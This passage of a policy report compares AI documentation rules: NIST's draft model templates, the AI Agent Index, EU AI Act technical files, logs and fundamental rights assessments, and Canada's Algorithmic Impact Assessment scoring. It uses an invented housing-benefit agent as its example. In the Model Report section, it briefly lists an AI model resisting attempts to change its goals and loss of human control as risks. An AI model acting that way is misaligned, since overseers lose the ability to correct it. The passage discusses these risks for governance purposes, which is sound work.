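NIST leaves the balance to each organisation's context and objectives. This is sensible for length and format but riskier for disclosure, because a supplier that wants to sell its model has an interest in treating an embarrassing result as proprietary. The draft recommends feedback from the document's audiences, but only as far as the organisation's own objectives call for it, and a tenant who loses rent money is unlikely to read a model document.

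Amironesei and Dunietz consider a document fresh if it matches the latest version of the dataset or model. This definition is a problem for agents, because a document would still count as fresh after the benefit office changed its agent's permissions.

### The dispute over system-level documentation

This gap follows from the draft's definition of an AI model, which covers only the architecture and parameters, roughly the structure of the network and the numbers set during training. The definition excludes an agent's tools, permissions and memory, and even the guardrail classifiers that providers often supply with a model to check its output.

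NIST originally considered including documentation of whole systems. Its *Extended Outline* (2025), which preceded the draft, used "system documentation" to mean a description of the models and all the software that "orchestrates, constrains, and connects them". NIST reported substantial interest in the idea but dropped it from the scope, reasoning that such documents would have to deal with architectural choices, interactions between models and many different uses, and that researchers and companies had less experience with them.

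The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks arise from how components interact, according to *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CADE's summary of its submission. CDT pointed to several existing research frameworks for system documentation and asked NIST to acknowledge the subject's importance and commit to future work on it.

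The July draft answers the objection without naming CDT. Amironesei and Dunietz leave system documentation to future work, without giving a date, because they consider the practice less mature. In a note to reviewers, they say they have found no "principled basis" for including some components around a model while excluding others. If the document covered a guardrail classifier, it would be hard to justify leaving out the software that decides when the classifier runs, and so on until it covered the entire system. They invite suggestions for a wider boundary that would avoid this problem.

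A system's boundary is hard to draw, but that doesn't justify documenting only the model. A standard could ask for a short list of tools, permissions and safeguards without describing the full architecture, much as a food label lists allergens without giving the recipe. The choice of items would be somewhat arbitrary, as the contents of most forms are.

The evidence on the maturity of AI documentation is mixed. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a CDT study, analysed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting data, models, systems and methods, along with 21 empirical studies of their use. NIST therefore has a body of work to draw on, but much less of it covers agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several formats for documenting AI systems but finds none comparable to its own for agents. NIST's argument is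 therefore strongest for agents, where a description of the model alone leaves out the most.

The draft offers a way around its limit by letting providers and profile writers add top-level fields to the templates. Amironesei and Dunietz also expect much of their guidance to apply to components outside the model, with some adaptation. An industry group could write a profile for agents, with fields for tools and permissions, before NIST returns to the subject, but suppliers would not have to use it.

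### Comments on the drafts

NIST accepted comments on the July draft until 16 September 2026 and has indicated that the next revision may be final. Submissions become part of the public record, but no comments on this draft seem to have appeared online by early December. The available comments come from earlier stages.

In its response to the outline, the software industry group BSA (2025) asked for tiers of documentation and better protection of proprietary information. The July draft partly meets both requests through its profiles and its advice to leave out proprietary material.

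Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes a listening session that the non-profit held with NIST and a committee of businesses in early 2026. Participants favoured using profiles to combine common definitions with the needs of different industries. They also asked for plain language, worked examples and trials outside the technology sector. The July draft contains no completed sample document, although NIST asks reviewers what kinds of example would help. A blank form gives small deployers in particular little idea of how much detail to expect from a supplier.

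### What the AI Agent Index found

The AI Agent Index is the most detailed public attempt to document agents as whole products. For the first edition, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about safety. Staufer and colleagues published a revised edition in February 2026, covering 30 agents as of 31 December 2025.

The selection began with 95 candidates, found using language models with web search. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited oversight, pursue complex goals through at least three tool calls of its own, change its environment and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering and suitable for general purposes. In addition, it needed high public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion or a developer prominent in AI safety commitments and similar groups. The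 30 agents that qualified were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. An agent that a benefit office built for its own use would not qualify, but the platform it was built on might.

Seven of the researchers coded 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in total. The fields covered the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, and safety. The researchers used public information and did not test the agents' behaviour. A second person reviewed each entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four entries drew substantive comments.

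| Publicly documented | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Support for tools through the Model Context Protocol | 20 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Isolation of the agent from other systems | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

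The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. These gaps included more than half of the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (135 of 240), but only 92 of the other 1,110. Business platforms had the highest share of missing safety information, at 66 per cent, even though companies use them to automate work that affects customers and staff.

A completed entry can still leave out what a risk assessor needs. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and its entry for possible actions reads "File system, bash commands, MCP". That is accurate, but MCP lets users connect almost any tool, so only the organisation that connects the tools can complete the list.

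Test documentation has a similar weakness. HubSpot reports that an outside company ran penetration tests (simulated attacks) on its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results. A buyer therefore has HubSpot's statement that the agents were tested, but no information about how well they did.

The number of system cards is also uncertain. Staufer and colleagues count four in their main findings, for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but their case study of ChatGPT Agent mentions only two. Deciding whether a card is about an agent or its model takes some judgement. Even the Claude Code entry describes the risks Anthropic evaluated using the system card for a model, Opus 4.5.

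### How to interpret missing information

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something did not exist. The distinction matters because a developer may run safety tests without publishing them, or show the results only to customers under contract. They searched only in English and Mandarin, and note that the Chinese developers in the Index, most of which had no published safety framework, may simply not document their compliance publicly.

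*Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge announcement of the Index, goes further and describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. The Index can't establish this, because some developers may have no evidence to withhold.

Without the missing information, outsiders can't check the safety of these products. A small deployer that can't demand private documents is in much the same position whether the supplier did no tests or kept them secret. Developers that publish benchmark scores but no safety results have at least decided that some test results are worth publishing. The findings were almost a year old by December 2026, so a buyer should recheck any individual entry.

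### What developers say about tracing and testing

Interviews with developers suggest that results are also missing because agents are difficult to test. Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* (June 2026). All had worked on agents for users and had tried to address the risks.

Each participant completed a questionnaire and then an interview of about an hour. They ranked five risks relevant to their product and drew a "bow-tie" diagram for one that their team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Participants then added controls that make the causes less likely or the consequences less severe. If the risk were a wrongful suspension of benefits, a second identity check would go on the left and an emergency payment on the right.

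Sixteen of the 35 raised the problem of actions that nobody could adequately explain or trace. One said that clients in high-stakes or regulated settings needed a record of "each and every step". Another prioritized tracing because the team could not easily fix an output it could not reproduce. Eight were concerned about who was accountable for an agent's actions, including one whose product combined agents from several teams.

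Ten participants described a lack of resources for assessing risk. A developer of a legal and compliance agent said there was "almost no way" to establish which answers were correct. Another had trouble getting enough examples specific to the client's work. Participants also doubted that standard benchmarks reflected what happens in a live environment. A template with a better evaluation field would not solve these problems with the tests themselves.

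The interviews also suggest that developers might not describe affected parties well. Participants paid most attention to risks to their product's performance, adoption or legal compliance, and less to wider effects such as job losses. If that is typical, many developers would leave the optional stakeholder field in NIST's profile blank or list only customers.

The findings may not be typical, because all the participants worked for one company. The counts show how many people raised a subject, not how common the problem is, and Lee and colleagues relied on the developers' own accounts. But they recruited people with experience of reducing risks, who were probably more aware of them than most. If these developers struggled to trace and test their agents, less experienced teams are unlikely to find it easy.

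### What a deployer still lacks

If the supplier of the benefit agent's model filled in every field of NIST's default profile honestly and in detail, the office would know much more about the model than most deployers do now, but it would still have to find out a lot for itself.

| Question | In the complete model document | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | General tasks, such as extracting figures and drafting letters | The decision to suspend a payment |
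| What can it do? | Test results for the model | What it can read and change through the office's five tools |
| How often is it wrong? | Error rates on the supplier's test data | How often it confuses residents with the same name |
| What limits the harm? | Training to refuse harmful requests | Whether caseworkers catch wrongful suspensions |
| What has changed? | Model versions and updates | New permissions and new notes in the case memory |
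| Whom does it affect? | Broad groups of users and other people | Claimants' families, landlords and residents who never applied |

Only the office can fill in most of the last column. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers and regulators "false assurance". In this case, a manager who sees a low error rate for reading forms could conclude that suspensions are safe, when the more serious danger is reading the wrong person's income correctly.

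The office can ask the supplier for information that the supplier doesn't publish. Amironesei and Dunietz expect documents for customers and regulators to be more comprehensive than public ones, and a contract could require notice of model updates or access to detailed test results. The office would still need to run its own trials with its own tools and forms. A complete model document would reduce the work in those trials by showing which weaknesses to test first.

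## The EU AI Act: technical files, logs and fundamental rights assessments

NIST's framework and draft templates are voluntary, so a supplier can refuse to tell the benefit office how it tested a product. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, will make much of this documentation compulsory there. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems and leaves most other systems largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build products on.

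For a high-risk system, the Act divides the documentation between the provider and the deployer. The provider describes the system and its risks before selling it. The deployer monitors the system in use. In some cases, the deployer must also assess beforehand how its use of the system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to social and housing assistance. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties, and for a system like the benefit agent they will apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

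Suppose the invented town is in the EU and its housing-benefit office bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another company's language model. The software company is the provider and the office is the deployer. If the office had built the agent itself, it would have the duties of both.

### Why the benefit agent is high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, listed in Annex I, or if its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III. One of those uses is evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or deciding to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" those benefits, for a public authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include housing benefits and interpret the four verbs as covering every decision of this kind, so a decision to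 suspend benefits should count.

Having a caseworker confirm each suspension would not change the classification. In one of the Commission's examples, a system flags benefit applications that may be fraudulent, and a case handler investigates them. The system is still high-risk because a flag can lead to delay or suspension. The US Office of Personnel Management took the opposite approach to hiring tools. The Commission's approach protects claimants better because the office must document the human check as a safeguard and can't use it as a reason to skip the documentation.

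A provider can exempt a system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as translating applications. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exemption is never available for profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's economic situation. *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, expects many systems that evaluate eligibility for benefits to count as profiling. The benefit agent almost certainly does, because it judges households by their incomes.

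The provider also couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the agent into a form reader, an income checker and a payment module. The European Commission's draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system, and applies this to agents that work through "linked actions". A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, another law firm, called this a particularly helpful signal. The approach suits agents because most of their tools look harmless on their own.

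The definition of AI leaves a larger gap. If the office replaced the agent with a database query that lists income mismatches, the query would probably not count as an AI system, because it follows fixed rules and infers nothing. If so, the office would have none of these duties, even though a mistake on the list could cost a family its rent money.

### What the provider records

| Provision | What the provider must do | Example for the benefit agent |
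|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Tests how often the agent looks up the wrong person |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Keep a technical file on purpose, design, tests, limits and changes | Explains how the language model connects to the payment control |
| Article 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Logs each income lookup and suspension order |
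| Article 13 | Give deployers instructions for use | Warns that nobody has tested the agent on handwritten forms |

Article 9 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand and judge the residual risk acceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so the provider has much the same freedom as an organisation setting its risk tolerance under NIST's Map 1.5.

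Article 9 is narrower than Map in that it covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. If a town has too few caseworkers to check suspensions properly, the provider can warn against understaffing but can't hire more staff, so that risk belongs in the office's own records.

Annex IV comes close to the system-level documentation that NIST left to future work. The technical file must describe how the software components fit together, how the provider used or modified other companies' components, and how the system interacts with outside software. It must also include signed and dated test reports and describe the system's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The EU avoids NIST's difficulty over where a system ends by defining the system as whatever the provider puts on the market,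 which excludes tools that a deployer connects later.

Annex IV has no separate entry for permissions. A careful provider would state in the architecture description that the agent can suspend a payment but not restart one, but another provider could describe the connection to the payment system without mentioning this and might still satisfy a regulator who did not know to ask about permissions.

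The office gets the system's instructions for use, not its technical file. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and logging. The provider must keep the technical file for ten years for the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through these authorities. It also lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for the technical file.

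Providers of benefit systems assess their own conformity, and no outside body has to examine the file before the agent goes on sale, so the file is mostly the provider's account of its own tests. Technical standards could make those tests more consistent, but they are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

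The provider also depends on its own suppliers. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or other component of a high-risk system, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus exposes suppliers to fines if they don't comply. But the rule exempts free and open-source tools, including many that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. If such a tool's description is wrong, the provider has to find the error itself.

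### Logs and monitoring

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. For other systems, the provider decides whether the log includes each tool call, its result and any later correction, all of which matter for estimating risk.

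Under Article 26, the office, as the deployer, must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the agent performs. If it has reason to believe that the agent poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

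Six months is short for this purpose. The logs would contain about 600 suspensions, roughly the number of error-free cases the office needs to show that it is within its risk tolerance. The office would have to check every suspension before deleting the logs, and an appeal that succeeded after eight months would come too late to be included. The office can keep logs for longer, but data protection law limits how long it can store details of people's incomes without a good reason.

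Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The office would clearly have to inform claimants, but it may not have to inform the adult son whose earnings the agent looks up, because the decision is about his parent's benefit.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 (*Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*) requires certain deployers to assess a system before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses a high-risk system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A contractor that runs housing benefit for a town would therefore need an assessment, but an ordinary company that uses AI to screen job applicants would not, even though its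 system is high-risk.

The assessment has six parts. The entries below assume that, after the no-go decision in its NIST record, the office limited the agent to 20 suspensions a day and now has a caseworker confirm each one.

| Required content | Invented entry for the benefit agent | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Process in which the deployer will use the system | Checking applications and incomes, and proposing suspensions to caseworkers | The office |
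| Period and frequency of use | Every working day for two years; about 1,200 suspensions a year | The office |
| Categories of people and groups affected | Claimants, partners, children, other relatives, residents with similar names, individual landlords | The office; data protection assessment |
| Specific risks of harm | Rent arrears after a lookup of the wrong person; a letter that reveals a relative's earnings; more errors on handwritten forms | Instructions for use; the office's trials |
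| Human oversight | A caseworker opens the income record before confirming a suspension | Instructions for use |
| Response if harm occurs | Payment restarts within one working day; emergency payments; an appeals desk; a named manager can stop the agent | The office |

This is a better record of affected people than NIST's draft model template would produce. The third part is compulsory and applies whether or not a person uses the system, so an office that left out the claimants' families would fail to comply. The sixth part requires the office to plan for the harm before it happens. Article 27 covers only natural persons and groups, though, so the office could leave out a property company that loses rent. It also has no separate part for tools or permissions, so an office could describe its process accurately without mentioning that the agent can look up any resident.

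The article doesn't require the office to consult the people on its list, though the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, suggest that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. A tenants' group might know that some landlords begin eviction proceedings after a single missed payment, which would make the first harm in the table much more serious than the office assumed.

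#### From the assessment to a level of risk

Article 27 does not provide a method for rating harms or set a level of harm at which a deployer must stop. The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need its approval. A deployer could therefore describe a severe risk and still use the system, as long as it met the Act's other requirements.

Lawyers and regulators have proposed methods to fill this gap. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements for a model template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note that is explicitly not official guidance, offers a methodology to EU-funded researchers. The methodology rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method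 flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has released free software that also rates each affected right separately.

Rating each right separately is sensible because, if the office averaged its results, a minor effect on privacy could hide a severe effect on housing. But occasional wrongful suspensions and a rare mass failure both affect housing, so the office would still need to rate them as two scenarios.

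#### What the office may reuse

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier fundamental rights assessment or on an impact assessment by the provider. This could save a small office a lot of work, but Article 27 doesn't define "similar". If this town reused the assessment of a neighbouring town that has the same agent but twice as many caseworkers, the entry on human oversight would be misleading. The provider knows how the agent performs across its customers but probably doesn't know how many residents of this town share a name.

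The European Union's Omnibus also lets the office copy or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for high-risk processing of personal data. That assessment should cover the adult son, since the agent processes data about his earnings. It may contain little about a claimant's children, who can suffer from a missed payment even if no one misuses their data.

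The deployer must update the assessment if it "considers" that any part has changed, which gives the office a lot of discretion. The office could let the agent restart payments and still decide that the process, the people and the harms were all much the same as before.

#### The template

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees much of the Act, has to provide a questionnaire for the assessment but has not issued a final version. The Commission announced a draft on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft follows the six parts of Article 27 and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try it on one of their systems.

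Once the template is final, deployers must fill it in and send it to the market surveillance authority. The Commission plans an online tool for completing it. Public authorities will also have to register their use of high-risk systems and publish a summary of the assessment's findings in the EU database. That summary may be the easiest way for a landlord or a claimant's relative to find out what the office expected to go wrong.

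### Model Reports for general-purpose models

The language model inside the benefit agent comes under different rules. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give technical information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

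Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet these duties. Under its Safety and Security chapter, the provider of a model with systemic risk writes a Model Report with a high-level description of three things that are easy to confuse:

- **Capabilities** are what the model can do, such as planning over long periods, operating a computer or finding flaws in software.
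- **Propensities** are its tendencies, such as making things up or resisting attempts to change its goals.
- **Affordances** are what its surroundings make possible, including access to tools, computing power and physical systems.

A model might be able to find software flaws but rarely do so. If its provider connects it to the internet and a tool for running code, the provider changes its affordances without changing the model itself. NIST's draft model template would record this change poorly because it leaves out tools.

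The report also covers how people use the model, how the provider intends it to behave, the results of evaluations and any reports from independent evaluators. The provider must explain why it considers the systemic risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It must update the report if a change, for example access to additional tools, seriously weakens that reasoning. It normally updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

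The report is mainly for the AI Office, which should receive it by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the provider supplies an interim version. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Neither the software company nor the benefit office is entitled to the full report. It would have limited use for them anyway, because the Code concentrates on systemic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control, not on harms such as a wrongly suspended housing benefit.

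The quality of a Model Report depends on who checks it inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's requirement to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If one team held all four, the people who wanted to release a model could also approve the case for releasing it. European Parliament Research notes that following the Code, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

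### Agents that accept open-ended tasks

Most duties for high-risk systems depend on the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical file. This approach works for an agent sold to handle housing benefit, but less well for a general office agent that accepts any request, including a caseworker's request to check some claims and suspend the suspicious ones.

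The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) determine an agent's intended purpose by looking at how the provider presents it. If the provider markets the agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the agent is high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

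The case for this rule is that a company should not profit from broad marketing and then disclaim the consequences. Sales materials are also easy for a regulator to check. The case against it is that a provider that did not exclude any uses would have to manage the risks of credit scoring, asylum decisions and exam marking all at once, without knowing which tools each customer will connect. Requiring tests "appropriate to the intended purpose" also gives a provider very little guidance when the intended purpose covers every use.

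Many providers will probably respond by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, which the draft allows. An office that used such an agent for benefit decisions anyway would change the agent's intended purpose and, under Article 25, become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need its own risk management, technical file and instructions for use.

The original provider would normally have to supply technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. But the European Union's Omnibus removes this duty if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The office would then have the full duties of a provider without the information it needs to fulfil them, which is a strong reason to buy a product intended for benefits work. This outcome would be fair if the office had deliberately changed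 the system's purpose, but with an open-ended agent, one caseworker could change it by typing a request. The office would need to block such requests or restrict the agent's tools, since a written policy would not stop a caseworker from doing this by mistake.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), and the Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December.

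### When a new tool is a substantial modification

A similar problem arises when an agent keeps its purpose but gains a tool. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change, after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, and a deployer that makes such a modification becomes the provider.

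Giving the benefit agent a tool for suspending disability benefits would change its purpose, while correcting a spelling in a standard letter would not matter. Permission to restart payments is harder to classify. The agent would still be handling housing benefit, but the provider's tests would not cover restarts and the instructions on human oversight would be out of date. Unless the provider had planned for this permission, there is a good argument that the change affects compliance.

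The strongest reason to treat new tools as substantial modifications is that they change the effects an error can have, and earlier tests and logs provide little evidence about the new errors. The objection is that agents change constantly. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, stresses that the Act has to work for systems that change frequently. If every new tool required a fresh assessment, providers might delay improvements, including tools that make an agent safer, and offices might add tools without telling anyone.

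The Act offers a partial solution. For a system that continues to learn after it goes on the market, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and described it in the technical file. This could cover the agent's case memory, although the provider would struggle to predict how thousands of notes will affect later decisions. For tools, the provider could list the ones an office may switch on and include them in the initial assessment. Ten optional tools give 1,024 combinations, so the provider could not test them all. It could test the combinations that include payments most thoroughly and prohibit any that remain untested.

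The Commission has not yet settled the question. Its draft classification guidelines leave the details to separate guidance on responsibilities along the supply chain, and CERRE reported in June that the AI Office was also preparing guidance on substantial modification. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies that an outside assessment body is qualified to examine. The benefit agent needs no outside assessment, so the code would not affect it.

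### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus became law on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for systems such as the benefit agent. The EU said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; duties on staff AI literacy |
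| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, but not the postponed duties for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9, 11, 12, 13, 26 and 27 for Annex III systems, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products covered by Annex I, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
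| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last date matters most for the benefit office. If the agent is in service before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the provider and the office have until August 2030 to comply. The EU's recitals extend this grace period to further copies of the same model, so the provider could probably sell the unchanged agent to other towns in 2029 with the same deadline.

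The Act's original recitals treat a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A new payment permission could therefore end the grace period and bring all the duties into force at once. This protects residents from an agent that gains powers without a new assessment. It also gives the provider a reason to keep an old design, even if changing it would prevent wrongful suspensions.

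## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: from answers to an impact level

In Canada, a federal department answers 106 questions about a system, and an online tool adds up the points to place the system at one of four impact levels. A higher level brings stricter duties, such as a human decision-maker and approval from senior officials. By contrast, Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to describe the harm its system could do but gives no method for turning that description into a level of risk.

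The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), is compulsory under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020. The Secretariat supports the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments.

### Which systems need an assessment

The Directive covers administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 federal institutions. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems, although the Secretariat encourages departments to follow the rules for national security systems where they can. It does not apply to towns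 either, so in this section a federal department runs the invented housing-benefit office.

The department would still need an assessment if a caseworker confirmed each suspension, because the Directive also covers systems that only give an official a score, a summary or a recommendation.

The Directive also covers systems that don't use AI. The guide's examples include matching data from several sources and presenting it to an official, so a weekly list of income mismatches would probably need an assessment, even though it would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act. Systems are exempt if they apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, without replacing anyone's judgement.

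The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for the AIA. The department completes it at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what it built. It must publish the second version on the government's Open Government Portal in English and French.

It must also review the AIA on a schedule and update it when the system's functionality or scope changes. Under the guide, significant changes include new analytical capabilities, a different group of clients or a different service, but not security patches or retraining with little effect. Giving the agent permission to restart payments should therefore prompt an update, but the gradual growth of its case memory might not.

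### How the score works

The current scoring rules are in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automation, legal authority, public scrutiny | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it is hard to explain or keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
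| Decision | Type of decision, such as social assistance | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Degree of automation; effects on people and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security classification | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and when | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, audit trail, appeals, privacy | 37 | 67 |
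| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **77** |

If R is the raw impact score and M the mitigation score, the current score S is:

S = R, if M is below 80 per cent of 77

S = 0.85 × R, if M is at least 80 per cent of 77

Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a department needs at least 62 points to earn the deduction. The tool then expresses S as a percentage of 169. Level I runs from 0 to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75 and Level IV from 76 to 100.

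Each answer has a fixed weight. The Government of Canada has published code for the questionnaire that includes the weight in each answer's label, so outsiders can see how many points a "yes" adds. Data counts for slightly more than impact, with 55 points against 52.

The scored questions cover how serious an effect could be, but not how often the system makes mistakes. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the score mostly reflects consequences, with very little about probability. Two benefit agents could get the same score even if one looked up the wrong person in one of every 50 cases and the other in one of every 5,000.

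### What each level requires

The Secretariat last amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes were meant to improve transparency, senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring. The main duties below appear in the 2023 text and in the Secretariat's draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

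| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General description published | Reasons given to each client refused a benefit | As Level II | As Level II |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
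| Approval above the assistant deputy minister | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring outcomes and telling clients how to challenge a decision. The boundary between Levels II and III matters most to the benefit office, because suspending a payment requires a caseworker at Level III but not at Level II.

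### An invented score for the benefit agent

Suppose the department first plans an agent that recommends suspensions to a caseworker, then decides to have the agent suspend payments automatically. This changes one answer on the questionnaire and adds three points to the score. All scores in this example are invented, but an older version of the questionnaire also added three points for replacing a human decision.

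| Area | Agent recommends | Agent suspends automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 9 |
| Decision | 3 | 3 |
| Impact | 27 | 30 |
| Data | 24 | 24 |
| **Raw impact score** | **84** | **87** |
| Mitigation score | 55 of 77 | 55 of 77 |
| Share of 169 points | 49.7 per cent | 51.5 per cent |
| **Impact level** | **II** | **III** |

In both versions, the mitigation score is too low to qualify for the deduction. At Level III a human must make the final decision, so the department could not run the automatic version. The formula gives a sensible result in this case.

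The change raises the impact level only because the first version scored just below the boundary. If the other answers had totalled 14 points less, the change would have raised the score from 70 to 73. Both versions would then have been at Level II, and the agent could have suspended payments on its own, even though a household that lost its rent money would suffer the same harm.

The deduction can also reverse the result. If the department raised its mitigation score from 55 to 62, the automatic version's score would fall from 87 to about 74, or 43.8 per cent. That is Level II, so a human would no longer have to make the decision. Some of the seven extra points could come from publishing the department's data-quality procedures or keeping a better log of model changes, which are worthwhile measures but would not stop a wrongful suspension before the rent was due.

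There is a reasonable case for a deduction because it gives departments an incentive to add safeguards early. A gradual deduction would be safer, though. The present rule applies no deduction at 61 mitigation points and the full deduction at 62, so a single point can change who makes the decision.

### How the questions cover affected people

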